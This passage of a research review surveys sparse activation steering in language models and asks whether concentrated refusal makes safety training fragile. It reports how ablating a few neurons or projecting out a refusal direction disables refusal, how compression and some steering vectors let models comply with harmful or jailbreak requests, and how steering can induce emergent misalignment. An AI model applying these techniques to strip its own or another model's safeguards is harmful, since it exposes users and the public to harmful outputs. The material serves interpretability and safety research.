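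English is an exception. Wong and colleagues found few English features, and removing them had almost no effect. They suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in these models. A small set of components may be easiest to find when it moves a model away from its default, for example by making it switch to French or refuse a request. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also treat English as the default, and report that steering a small set of features made Hindi or Spanish the default in Llama-3 8B.

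A feature is a direction that can involve many coordinates, so a behaviour that depends on few features may still depend on many coordinates. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) tested coordinates directly. It averaged activations over 50 sentences and chose the 400 coordinates that differed most from a reference, which was either the English average or the same language's average at a middle layer. It then overwrote those coordinates at one middle layer with scaled averages from the final layer.

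Four hundred coordinates are 8 to 10 per cent of the total in the models tested. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because even a dense vector keeps much of its length in its largest tenth. Better evidence comes from Llama2-7B, where changing 50 coordinates, or 1.2 per cent, gave a score of 13.6, compared with 15.8 for 400. The score multiplies the share of answers in the right language by their translation quality. But averages from the final layer may be much larger than the values they replace, so changing even 50 coordinates could be a strong intervention.

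The chosen coordinates also overlap between languages. Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400, and Chinese and Spanish share 100, while two random sets of that size would share about 39. Some of the shared coordinates may have little to do with language. This comparison used the middle-layer reference, so it would pick up any coordinate that changes between the two layers regardless of the text.

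Wong and colleagues compared several methods on the same translation task. The table shows the same kind of score, averaged over three models and twelve languages.

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No steering | 1.6 |
| Selected coordinates, middle-layer reference | 6.8 |
| Selected coordinates, English reference | 10.3 |
| Difference in means, all coordinates | 20.5 |
| A few autoencoder features | 21.8 |
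| Naming the language in the prompt | 30.8 |

The ordinary difference in means did almost as well as the selected features, so steering language doesn't require a sparse vector. The comparison is less fair to the coordinate-based method, because Wong and colleagues added its values as a vector instead of overwriting the old values. In its original form, this method scored 16.6 in Llama2-7B with the middle-layer reference, while two earlier methods that change language-specific neurons scored 15.1 and 7.8.

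### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers, in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it writes by the length of the whole block's output, measuring both while the model was producing the answer itself.

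They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements. Its training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which they called H-Neurons, made up between 0.001 and 0.035 per cent of each model's neurons. There were about nine in Llama-3.1-8B and 160 in Mistral-7B.

On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Most of them also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. The exception on things that don't exist was Llama-3.1-8B's classifier, which was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for random neurons.

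The percentage is tiny partly because of the penalty. If 50 neurons carry much the same information, a classifier trained this way can keep a few and ignore the rest. Some of the information does seem to be widespread, since a classifier using about 160 random neurons in Mistral-7B detected answers about invented things with 81 per cent accuracy. A small set of neurons is enough to predict hallucinations fairly well, but many more could help produce them.

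Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons control behaviour by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user who disputed a correct answer, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result.

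The effect seems modest. If the reported average slopes are in percentage points, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about 9 points in the three smaller models and 7 in the three larger ones. The response was also uneven; in Gemma-3-4B, for instance, giving in to users first rose and then fell. The evidence that these neurons predict hallucination is much stronger than the evidence that they can be used to control it, and the researchers acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying them doesn't control it well enough.

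### Longer reasoning and the word "wait"

Some models solve hard problems by writing a long chain of reasoning in which they check their own steps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, tried to produce this behaviour without training models for it. They collected 160 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, each with one long, correct, reflective answer and one short, wrong, unreflective answer. They ran the pairs through a model and chose the 150 to 200 feed-forward neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds of answer.

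More than half of the neurons with large differences were in the last layer. This may be weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because ranking neurons by the raw size of the difference favours layers where activations are generally large. The pairs also differed in length, correctness and reflection at once, so the neurons can't be linked to any one of these.

Amplifying the neurons did not reliably cause reflection, so the researchers also inserted the word "wait" after sentences that contained several digits. In their final method, the amplification is strongest just after this word and then fades. At t tokens after "wait", each chosen activation is multiplied by

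1 + α(0.17 − 0.033 log(t − 0.997))

With α = 4, the reported setting, the multiplier is about 2.4 at the first token, 1.4 at the tenth and 1 (no change) after about 170 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 mathematics problems.

| Change to the model | Accuracy | Average length | Answers with reflective phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.2% | 328 | 10.2% |
| "Wait" inserted | 66.0% | 377 | 47.8% |
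| Neurons amplified by a constant | 69.2% | 329 | 11.4% |
| Both | 66.4% | 385 | 45.4% |
| "Wait" inserted, with fading amplification | 72.0% | 369 | 49.4% |

Inserting the word "wait" caused nearly all of the increase in length and reflection. Some of the increase in reflection may be automatic, because "wait" itself counts as a reflective phrase. Amplifying the neurons mainly improved accuracy, which was 6 points higher with fading amplification than with "wait" alone.

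Compared with the unchanged model, though, the gain was only 2.8 points, or 14 problems out of 500. A version of the model specialised in mathematics gained 8 points, and the older Qwen2-7B gained 0.4. None of these comparisons includes random neurons amplified on the same schedule, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the choice of neurons.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the top-ranked neuron in different versions of the model. It behaved similarly in the base model and in a version trained for long reasoning, but its activation was close to zero in a version trained to follow instructions. Multiplying an activation that small has little effect, so this kind of control only works when the model already uses the neuron.

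### Behaviours without a coherent direction

Other behaviours are much harder to steer. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama2-7B-chat, including personality traits, political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous tendencies. Each had a set of questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. The researchers computed a difference in means from 250 questions, added it at layer 13, and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed on 500 other questions.

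Steering moved the preference in the intended direction on average, but in the opposite direction for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour, and at 50 per cent steering was no more reliable than chance.

The best predictor of success was whether the individual differences agreed in direction. Each training question gives one difference, the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer, and the steering vector s is the average of these. If all the differences have the same length L, their average cosine similarity with s is

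average of (difference · s) / (L‖s‖) = ‖s‖² / (L‖s‖) = ‖s‖ / L

For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5. Their average, (3, 0), has length 3, and its cosine similarity with each of them is 3/5. The more the differences point in different directions, the more they cancel and the shorter the steering vector becomes.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the study, reports the ratio L/‖s‖, with L as the average length. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable, which corresponds to cosines of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even 500 differences in random directions would each have a cosine of about 0.04 with their average, so the less steerable behaviours may have a weak shared direction.

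Separation along the steering vector also predicted how well steering worked. For steerable behaviours, activations with matching and non-matching answers formed two distinct clusters along this vector, while for the others they overlapped. Braun also trained classifiers to find better boundaries, and these separated the activations even for the less steerable behaviours. This separation is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, even if the labels are random.

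The thesis tested two other possible causes. The first was that the differences vary too much in length for a single steering strength to suit them all, but relative to their average, the lengths varied about as much for steerable behaviours as for the rest. The second was poor training prompts. Braun compared seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly better, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

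Adding instructions made the individual differences agree much more but didn't make steering more reliable, probably because the same instruction precedes every question and so contributes the same amount to every difference. Agreement predicts which behaviours can be steered, but increasing it artificially doesn't improve steering. Braun accepts that the evidence is correlational, and suggests that agreement and steerability may both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

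### What separates the two groups?

Some behaviours may be easier to control because their triggers are narrow. A plural subject or a French sentence is easy to recognise, whereas a political attitude can affect answers to many kinds of question. The overlapping activations that Braun and colleagues found are consistent with this. But none of these studies varied the breadth of a trigger while keeping everything else the same, so the idea remains untested.

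A fixed form of output is a less promising explanation for why some behaviours are easy to control. It might help in the case of refusal, since many refusals begin with stock phrases. But it is evidently not enough, because all 36 behaviours in the steering study had answers as short as "Yes" or "A", and many were still hard to steer. It is probably not necessary either, since language is easy to switch even though an answer in Japanese can take any form.

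The third candidate is heavy training on one response. Developers train chat models intensively to refuse, which might concentrate refusal in a few components. But sparse control doesn't require chat training, because Arora and colleagues found their verb circuit in a base model, which has had none. The hallucination neurons also predict false answers in base models, and Gao and colleagues found that later training changed them less than most other neurons. However, pre-training itself includes an enormous amount of practice at grammar and at staying in one language. Researchers could test the idea directly by training copies of a model on the same behaviour for different lengths of time and counting the neurons that control it in each copy.

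Differences in method may explain some of the contrast. The language studies searched for the best layer and strength, while Braun and colleagues used one layer for all 36 behaviours and mostly one strength. Their results also concern directions rather than the number of components. A behaviour could depend on five neurons that each write in a different direction and respond to different questions. Its average direction would be incoherent, but ablating the five neurons would still remove the behaviour. Nobody has looked for such neurons in the behaviours that resisted steering.

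## Does changing fewer components give more precise control?

Changing fewer components can give more precise control, but the number changed doesn't reliably predict precision. Methods that change only selected parts of a model often match or beat dense steering on the behaviour they target. Fewer studies have checked for effects on the model's other abilities, and those that did usually found that the selective methods had side effects too.

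### The argument and its weakest step

The argument for sparse control is that if a few components control a behaviour, changing only those should still change the behaviour, and the rest of the model should work as before.

The first premise roughly holds for refusal and a few other behaviours, but it fails for some. As the last section described, many attitudes have no coherent direction, so a sparser version has no reliable effect to keep. The weakest step is the last one, which assumes that the components important for one behaviour matter little for others.

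A small example shows that changing fewer coordinates doesn't always give more precise control. For a small change δ to the activations, the effect on a behaviour is approximately b · δ, where b lists how strongly the behaviour responds to each coordinate. The effect on another ability is approximately c · δ. Suppose b = (3, 1, 1, 1) and c = (2, 0, 0, 0). Changing only the first coordinate, with δ = (1, 0, 0, 0), moves the behaviour by 3 and the other ability by 2. Changing the other three, with δ = (0, 1, 1, 1), also moves the behaviour by 3 but leaves the other ability unchanged. If c were (0, 1, 1, 1) instead, changing only the first coordinate would be more precise. Precision therefore depends on how much b and c overlap.

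Using fewer components also tends to require larger changes. If a trimmed vector keeps a share s of the full vector's squared length, it has to be 1/√s times as long as the full vector to move the activations equally far in the original direction. A vector that keeps only the largest tenth of a Gaussian vector's entries has to be 1.5 times as long, and one that keeps the largest 1 per cent has to be about 3.5 times as long.

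### Steering at most 100 activations

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that dense steering is wasteful because it moves helpful and harmful parts of an activation together. They tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by steering single entries of one attention head's output in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Steering some entries raised accuracy, while steering others lowered it. The best entry raised it from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for an earlier method that steers whole heads. This small lead may be due to chance, because the entry was the best of about 32.

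Their full method, AUSteer, ranks entries by counting. It runs the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers and records how often each entry is higher for the correct one. An entry that is higher in 90 per cent of pairs scores 0.9, and so does one that is lower in 90 per cent. The method then rescales the top-ranked entries:

x ← x + γx

where γ is α times the score for entries that are usually higher with correct answers, and minus α times the score for entries that are usually lower.

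The table gives average accuracy on five tests of common sense and mathematics. The last column shows the better result from two versions, one for attention heads and one for feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Unsteered | Difference in means, all coordinates | Best earlier method | At most 100 entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
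| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% |

The choice of entries matters. In Gemma, steering randomly chosen entries gave only 79.1 per cent. But ranking entries by the size of the difference instead of by counting gave 83.1 per cent, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the new score.

Feng and colleagues describe the method as less intrusive, and it does change fewer entries, but the changes themselves are not smaller. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100, so an entry with a score of 0.9 is multiplied by 8.2 at the lowest value and by 91 at the highest. In one case, the best setting changed only two entries, with α at 100.

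In addition, the formula works as intended only when the activation is positive. Suppose an entry is usually −1 for correct answers and −2 for incorrect ones. It is higher for correct answers, so γ is positive, but multiplying −1 by 8.2 gives −8.2, which moves the entry away from its usual value for correct answers.

The main experiments measured only the tasks that the researchers were steering. The entries chosen for different tasks hardly overlapped, but this doesn't establish that each set is specialised. The score measures whether an entry distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, and an entry could be needed for a task even if it doesn't distinguish them.

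### Learning a mask

Another approach is to learn which coordinates to steer. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, train a steering vector v together with a mask m, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. They add α(m ⊙ v) to the residual stream. The training data consists of pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and training minimises

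−log σ(sβ(Δ₊ − Δ₋)) + a penalty on the size of m

Here Δ₊ is the amount by which steering raises the log-probability of the first answer, Δ₋ is the same for the second, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sign s is randomly set to 1 or −1 at each step and also multiplies the vector. This trains the vector to encourage the behaviour when added and discourage it when subtracted. The penalty pushes entries of the mask towards zero and adjusts according to how many are already zero. After training, the researchers round the mask to zeros and ones.

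The paper calls the remaining coordinates mediators, meaning that the prompt influences the behaviour through them. This causal framework doesn't show that there are only a few mediators, because the prompt's influence on the later layers passes through the whole residual stream, and the same reasoning would therefore apply to all the coordinates. The paper hypothesises that a small subset is sufficient.

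On a scale from 1 to 4, the dense vector scored 2.94 for power-seeking, 3.84 for hallucination and 3.98 for wealth-seeking. The masked versions scored 2.86 to 2.87, 3.73 to 3.77, and 3.96 respectively. The masks that Doan and colleagues measured kept 27 to 45 per cent of the coordinates. Their summary, 97 to 100 per cent of the effect with 10 to 30 per cent of the coordinates, uses the target range instead. A Gaussian vector trimmed to its largest 27 to 45 per cent of entries would keep about 75 to 90 per cent of its squared length, so it should keep most of its effect even without training to compensate.

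The researchers also found that 94 per cent of the change in activations one layer later was in the masked coordinates, which made up 27 per cent of all coordinates. They consider this evidence for sparse mediation, but the result is nearly automatic because the residual stream carries forward whatever is added to it. A change made only to certain coordinates will mostly still be in those coordinates one layer later. A better test would be whether the masked vector damages unrelated abilities less than the dense one, which the main experiments don't measure.

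### Turning a steering vector into edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, did measure the damage. Their method changes the weights of selected attention heads and neurons, and uses a steering vector to decide which ones. For each block, they compute the difference in means v between the block's outputs on answers with and without the desired behaviour. Each head or neuron in the block has an output matrix W and an average input μ, so its average output is Wμ. Its importance is

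g = cos(v, Wμ)

which is positive if the component usually writes towards the behaviour and negative if it writes away from it. The strength of the edit is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / u

where t and u are settings. With both at 0.2, components with importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 get strengths of 2, 0.5 and 0. The threshold t makes the edits sparse, because every component below it stays unchanged.

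The edit itself is

W ← W + λ v̂k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv rescaled to length 1. The vector k̂ is the input direction that makes the component write most strongly along v. The edit therefore has most effect on inputs where the component was already contributing to the behaviour or opposing it, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time. On average it pushes the output towards the behaviour in both cases. It changes few components, but each edited component can write to every coordinate, because v is generally dense.

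Sun and colleagues compared this method with AUSteer and with ITI, an older method that steers selected attention heads. They tried to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests written to get around its refusals. The last column is average accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
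| ITI, 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| ITI, 192 heads | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| AUSteer, 100 feed-forward entries | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, 2,000 attention entries | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

In each of the older methods, changing fewer components did less damage but also had less effect. Steer2Edit and the smaller version of AUSteer both lost about 0.2 points of accuracy for each point of refusal they gained, but Steer2Edit could increase refusal further at that rate.

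Steer2Edit also did better than dense steering. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both methods lowered accuracy from 76.6 to 76.0 per cent, but Steer2Edit raised refusals from 73.9 to 98.2 per cent, while dense steering raised them only to 85.4 per cent. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Steer2Edit raised refusals of borderline but harmless requests from 60 to 66 per cent. Dense steering raised them to 76 per cent and gave less protection. Sun and colleagues report that, at matched accuracy, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by an average of 17 per cent on safety, 10 per cent on truthfulness and 12 per cent on shortening reasoning.

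In LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the edits raised refusals from 67 to 97 per cent but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 48 to 27 per cent.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from sparsity. The sparsity threshold reportedly helped, but Steer2Edit also responds to the input, which dense steering does not. The best settings for safety and truthfulness mostly edited a small number of attention heads, but those for shorter reasoning weren't sparse and edited neurons throughout the network. Steering at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning.

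The examples used to build the vector also affect precision. With the original truthfulness labels on the training answers, the edits raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 40.3 to 53.1 per cent but lowered average accuracy on other tests from 65.8 to 62.7 per cent. When a different model labelled the answers, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose slightly less, to 50.6 per cent, but average accuracy on the other tests rose to 66.3 per cent. The two models disagreed on only 16 per cent of the labels. Choosing examples more carefully may improve precision as much as choosing fewer components.

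### Few features, many coordinates

Steering with a sparse autoencoder is sparse in a different sense, because it uses a few of the autoencoder's features instead of a few coordinates. A steering vector built from features is

v = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is the amount of it. Most of the z values can be zero while every entry of v is nonzero. For example, let d₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and d₂ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Three units of the first feature and one of the second give (2, 1, 2, 1). Steering with one feature usually changes every coordinate, and steering one coordinate usually changes many features a little.

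Researchers hope that features separate concepts better than coordinates do, so that a vector made of a few features will contain less irrelevant information. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used features to try to remove irrelevant information from ordinary steering vectors in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They scored each feature by the difference between its average activations on positive and negative examples, divided by the sum of its variances on the two sets. They then multiplied the activations of the top k features by a factor m, left the rest unchanged, converted the result back into residual stream vectors, and computed a steering vector from those.

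The method doesn't actually remove anything. They also add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so an activation h becomes

h′ = h + (m − 1) × (the chosen features' contribution to h)

and a difference in means r becomes

r′ = r + (m − 1) × (the chosen features' contribution to r)

Multiplying the chosen features by m increases their share of the push but leaves the "noise" in place. If they supplied 1 unit and everything else supplied 9, then with m = 20 they would supply 20 units out of 29. This also makes the vector longer, so a fair comparison has to equalise the lengths or steering strengths.

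In Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the success rate of difference-in-means vectors by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts, and that of probe vectors by 4 to 14 points. The paper's summary gives the range as 4 to 16. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so a gain of 2 points is one prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of k and m, with k as high as 50,000 out of 131,072 features. If they chose the best combination using the same prompts, the method would tend to appear to help even if it had no real effect. An improvement is plausible, though, since amplifying the other features instead usually made steering worse.

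Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features by what adding the vector should do to the whole dictionary. The method starts from how often each feature is active in two sets of text, the starting text and the target text. If a feature is active with probability p in one set and q in the other, it contributes

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

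to the difference between them, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. A feature that is active 50 per cent of the time in one set and 10 per cent in the other contributes about 0.15 bits. One that is equally common in both contributes nothing.

Morise then estimates how adding a vector would change these probabilities, including those of features not meant to change. The method adds features one at a time, each time picking the one that brings the starting text closest to the target, but excluding any that would move the text too far from a reference set of ordinary text. It is designed to limit side effects directly, and it doesn't rely on the features having a clear meaning. Morise cites evidence that the features people find easiest to interpret are not necessarily the best for steering.

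The test was to make a model ask a particular type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method did better than Zhao and colleagues' method for six of seven types. With stronger steering, however, the outputs became less fluent or were no longer proper questions.

### Steering one trait and changing another

A steering vector meant to change another behaviour can also weaken refusal. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards or away from corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average attack success rate over these three traits and seven kinds of harmful prompt, most of them written to get around refusals.

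| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed from the vector | Learned direction removed from the vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the usual refusal direction from the steering vector helped only a little, so Li and Kasneci trained a direction to remove instead. They trained it to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting changes to the vector's intended effect and to refusals of harmless requests. On average, the corrected vectors had 88 to 113 per cent of the original effect, depending on the model. Refusals of harmless requests were at most about 4 percentage points higher than with the original vectors.

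These corrected vectors are more precise but not sparser, since subtracting a direction can change every coordinate. Removing two, four or eight directions worked less well overall than removing one. The separation also depended on the limits. In one test on Llama without either limit, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and most of the model's answers were useless. Part of the improvement in the Qwen models may come from extra refusal rather than repair, because their attack success rates fell below those of the unsteered models.

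Steering can have even broader effects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that steering with vectors taken from such models can have the same effect. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that got a coherent harmful answer rose from at most 3 per cent to between 11 and 58 per cent across six models. Vectors taken from models fine-tuned on secure code didn't cause comparable increases, so steering alone doesn't explain the rise.

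Much of this effect remained when Cao and colleagues reduced the vectors to a few directions. An intervention concentrated in a small part of the activation space can therefore still change behaviour across many topics.

Single neurons can mix behaviours as well. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that, in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, neurons linked to the model's remarks that someone may be testing it also write along refusal directions. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so changing its activation changes everything it writes. Choosing fewer neurons doesn't help if the remaining ones still affect both behaviours.

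### Where a behaviour is and where to change it

All the selective methods are based on the assumption that it helps to know where a behaviour is located. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for facts, such as the city a landmark is in. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already recalled correctly.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restoration recovers. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5.

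They then edited the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer, and measured success as

(new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Edits didn't work best in layers with large tracing effects, as they should have if location mattered. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At the layer that editors normally use, edits worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

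The 94.7 per cent needs careful interpretation because the edits had an average success score above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore be between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT2-XL, with other editing methods, and with a score for how well an edit leaves related facts unchanged. When they tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variation.

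An edit at one layer may override information that the residual stream picks up at other layers. If so, successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Similarly, AUSteer's success doesn't show that a model's common-sense or mathematical ability is located in a hundred activations.

Selection can still be useful despite this objection. The study covered only facts, in two fairly small models, and selected layers rather than neurons or coordinates. Selection clearly helps in other settings, since random entries worked much worse in AUSteer. Refusal may also be harder to change from a single place. When Sun and colleagues adapted a fact-editing method to strengthen refusal at one layer, the refusal rate rose only from 49.9 to 50.3 per cent, though the method's safeguards for ordinary text may have been too strict.

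Looking for where a change has the desired effect probably helps more than looking for where the information is. Cheng and colleagues' trimming experiments fit this view, because coordinates chosen by how sensitive the output is to them worked better than those with the largest entries. A method built for precision would also have to measure how sensitive other abilities are to the same coordinates (c in the example at the start of this section).

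### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Outperforming dense steering may be too easy a test for sparse steering, because users can often get the same behaviour by asking for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering models towards many concepts, found that prompting worked better than every steering method it tested. Fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines such as the difference in means. In the language experiments in the last section, naming the language in the prompt also worked better than steering.

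Morise's results are more favourable to steering. For five of seven question types, steering Gemma 2 9B with 100 features produced the requested type more reliably than prompting did. The comparison gives steering an advantage, because Morise reports steering's best result over a range of strengths, and prompting has no strength to vary. Still, it shows that selecting features better can close some of the gap that *AxBench* found.

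Fine-tuning did less well when Sun and colleagues trained models on the same small sets of examples they had used to compute the steering vectors. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, increased refusals of harmful requests but also made the models refuse harmless ones, roughly the same trade-off as dense steering. A much smaller form of fine-tuning, which adds a rank-one matrix to each of the main weight matrices, had almost no effect. Both methods used only examples of the desired behaviour, so training on a larger set that also included harmless requests might have been more precise.

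## Does concentration make safety training fragile?

Concentration can make safety training fragile, but only under further conditions. A behaviour spread over fifty neurons can be more fragile than one that depends on five, if the first needs all fifty to work and the second needs only one of its five. Removing a few chosen components often stops a model from refusing. The evidence is much weaker that ordinary changes, such as compression or harmless fine-tuning, weaken refusal *because* it is concentrated. Developers can train a model to spread refusal over more components. This usually makes the model slightly less capable, and sometimes has the larger drawback of making it refuse more harmless requests.

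### The argument

The case for fragility starts from three claims:

1. Refusal depends on a small share of a model's neurons, weights or directions.
2. The model hardly needs those parts for anything else.
3. Ordinary changes disturb them. These include fine-tuning, pruning (setting weights to zero) and quantisation (storing weights less precisely).

If all three are true, the argument goes, a model will lose refusal before it loses ability, and a developer who tests only ability won't notice.

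Refusal depends on a few neurons much more in some models than in others. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the neurons that mattered most for refusal from several chat models. Harmful answers rose from 2 to 86 per cent of requests in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0 to 20 per cent in Gemma 7B.

The three claims also aren't enough to support the conclusion, because they don't show whether other parts of the model can take over or how much disturbance refusal can tolerate. Concentration alone gives no reason to expect refusal to fail before general ability, which has concentrated weak points too. Zeroing a single weight can leave some models unable to write a sentence.

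### Equally sparse, but not equally fragile

Suppose a change has a 10 per cent chance of removing each of a model's neurons. The table shows how often refusal would fail in four imaginary models.

| Neurons that carry refusal | Neurons that must survive | Chance that refusal fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | any 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | all 5 | 41% |
| 50 | all 50 | 99.5% |
| 50 | any 25 | practically zero |

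The first two models are equally sparse, but one is about 40,000 times as likely to fail as the other. Spreading refusal from 5 to 50 neurons makes it more likely to fail if all 50 have to work. Spare capacity protects refusal, and counting neurons doesn't measure it.

A model can also have one sufficient part and many backups. Suppose five neurons in successive layers can each write one unit along the refusal direction, but each does so only if no earlier one has, and the model refuses whenever that unit is present. In the intact model, only the first neuron is active, and it is sufficient for refusal. But if we ablate it, the second writes the unit instead, and so on, so the model keeps refusing until all five are ablated.

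Although the neurons are redundant, all five still write along the same direction, so projecting out that direction would disable them together.

### Self-repair

Real models compensate in a similar way, as we saw earlier. *The Hydra Effect* describes this with a simple equation, in which u is the input signal, x is one component's output and y is the final result:

y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

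Normally x = u, so the component supplies the whole result. If we set x to zero, f supplies u instead and the result doesn't change.

The researchers ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If a middle layer normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score, ablating it would lower that score by about 3.

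Redundancy can arise without anyone designing for it. This model developed it despite being trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce redundancy.

It is unclear how much of this applies to refusal, because the experiment covered only facts. In most chat models, projecting out one direction stops refusal, so any backups in those models must either be too weak to restore it or write along much the same direction.

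### Can a model lose refusal and keep its abilities?

The evidence that refusal is separate from ability is mixed. In earlier experiments, removing refusal caused little loss of accuracy, but the directions that safety training changes most were useful for mathematics.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned the weights behind harmful answers while keeping the loss of ability within a fixed limit. This worked better in models with safety training, which suggests that safety training concentrates the capacity for harmful answers in fewer weights. Pruning also made these models refuse more.

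Pruning kept some safety-trained versions of Llama and OLMo less harmful even after the researchers disabled refusal. The benefit disappeared in an instruction-tuned Mistral model without explicit safety training. Separation can therefore help defenders as well as attackers, and a model's safety doesn't have to depend entirely on refusal.

### What compression does to refusal

Compression is a good test of the argument because it does not target refusal. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that pruning the smallest 10 or 20 per cent of weights weakened refusal, and that the size of the effect depended on the type of safety training. In one example, a model at full precision refused to write a phishing message but wrote it after 4-bit quantisation.

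The paper suggests that safety training relies on small weights, which this kind of pruning removes first. However, safety training mostly adjusts existing weights. A change from 0.50 to 0.51 is small, but pruning may well keep the weight because the weight itself is not small.

Refusal can also seem to fail first for a purely statistical reason. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantisation flipped 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers between right and wrong, but overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent because most of the flips cancelled out. Flips between refusing and complying can't cancel out in a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, because there are hardly any harmful answers to turn into refusals.

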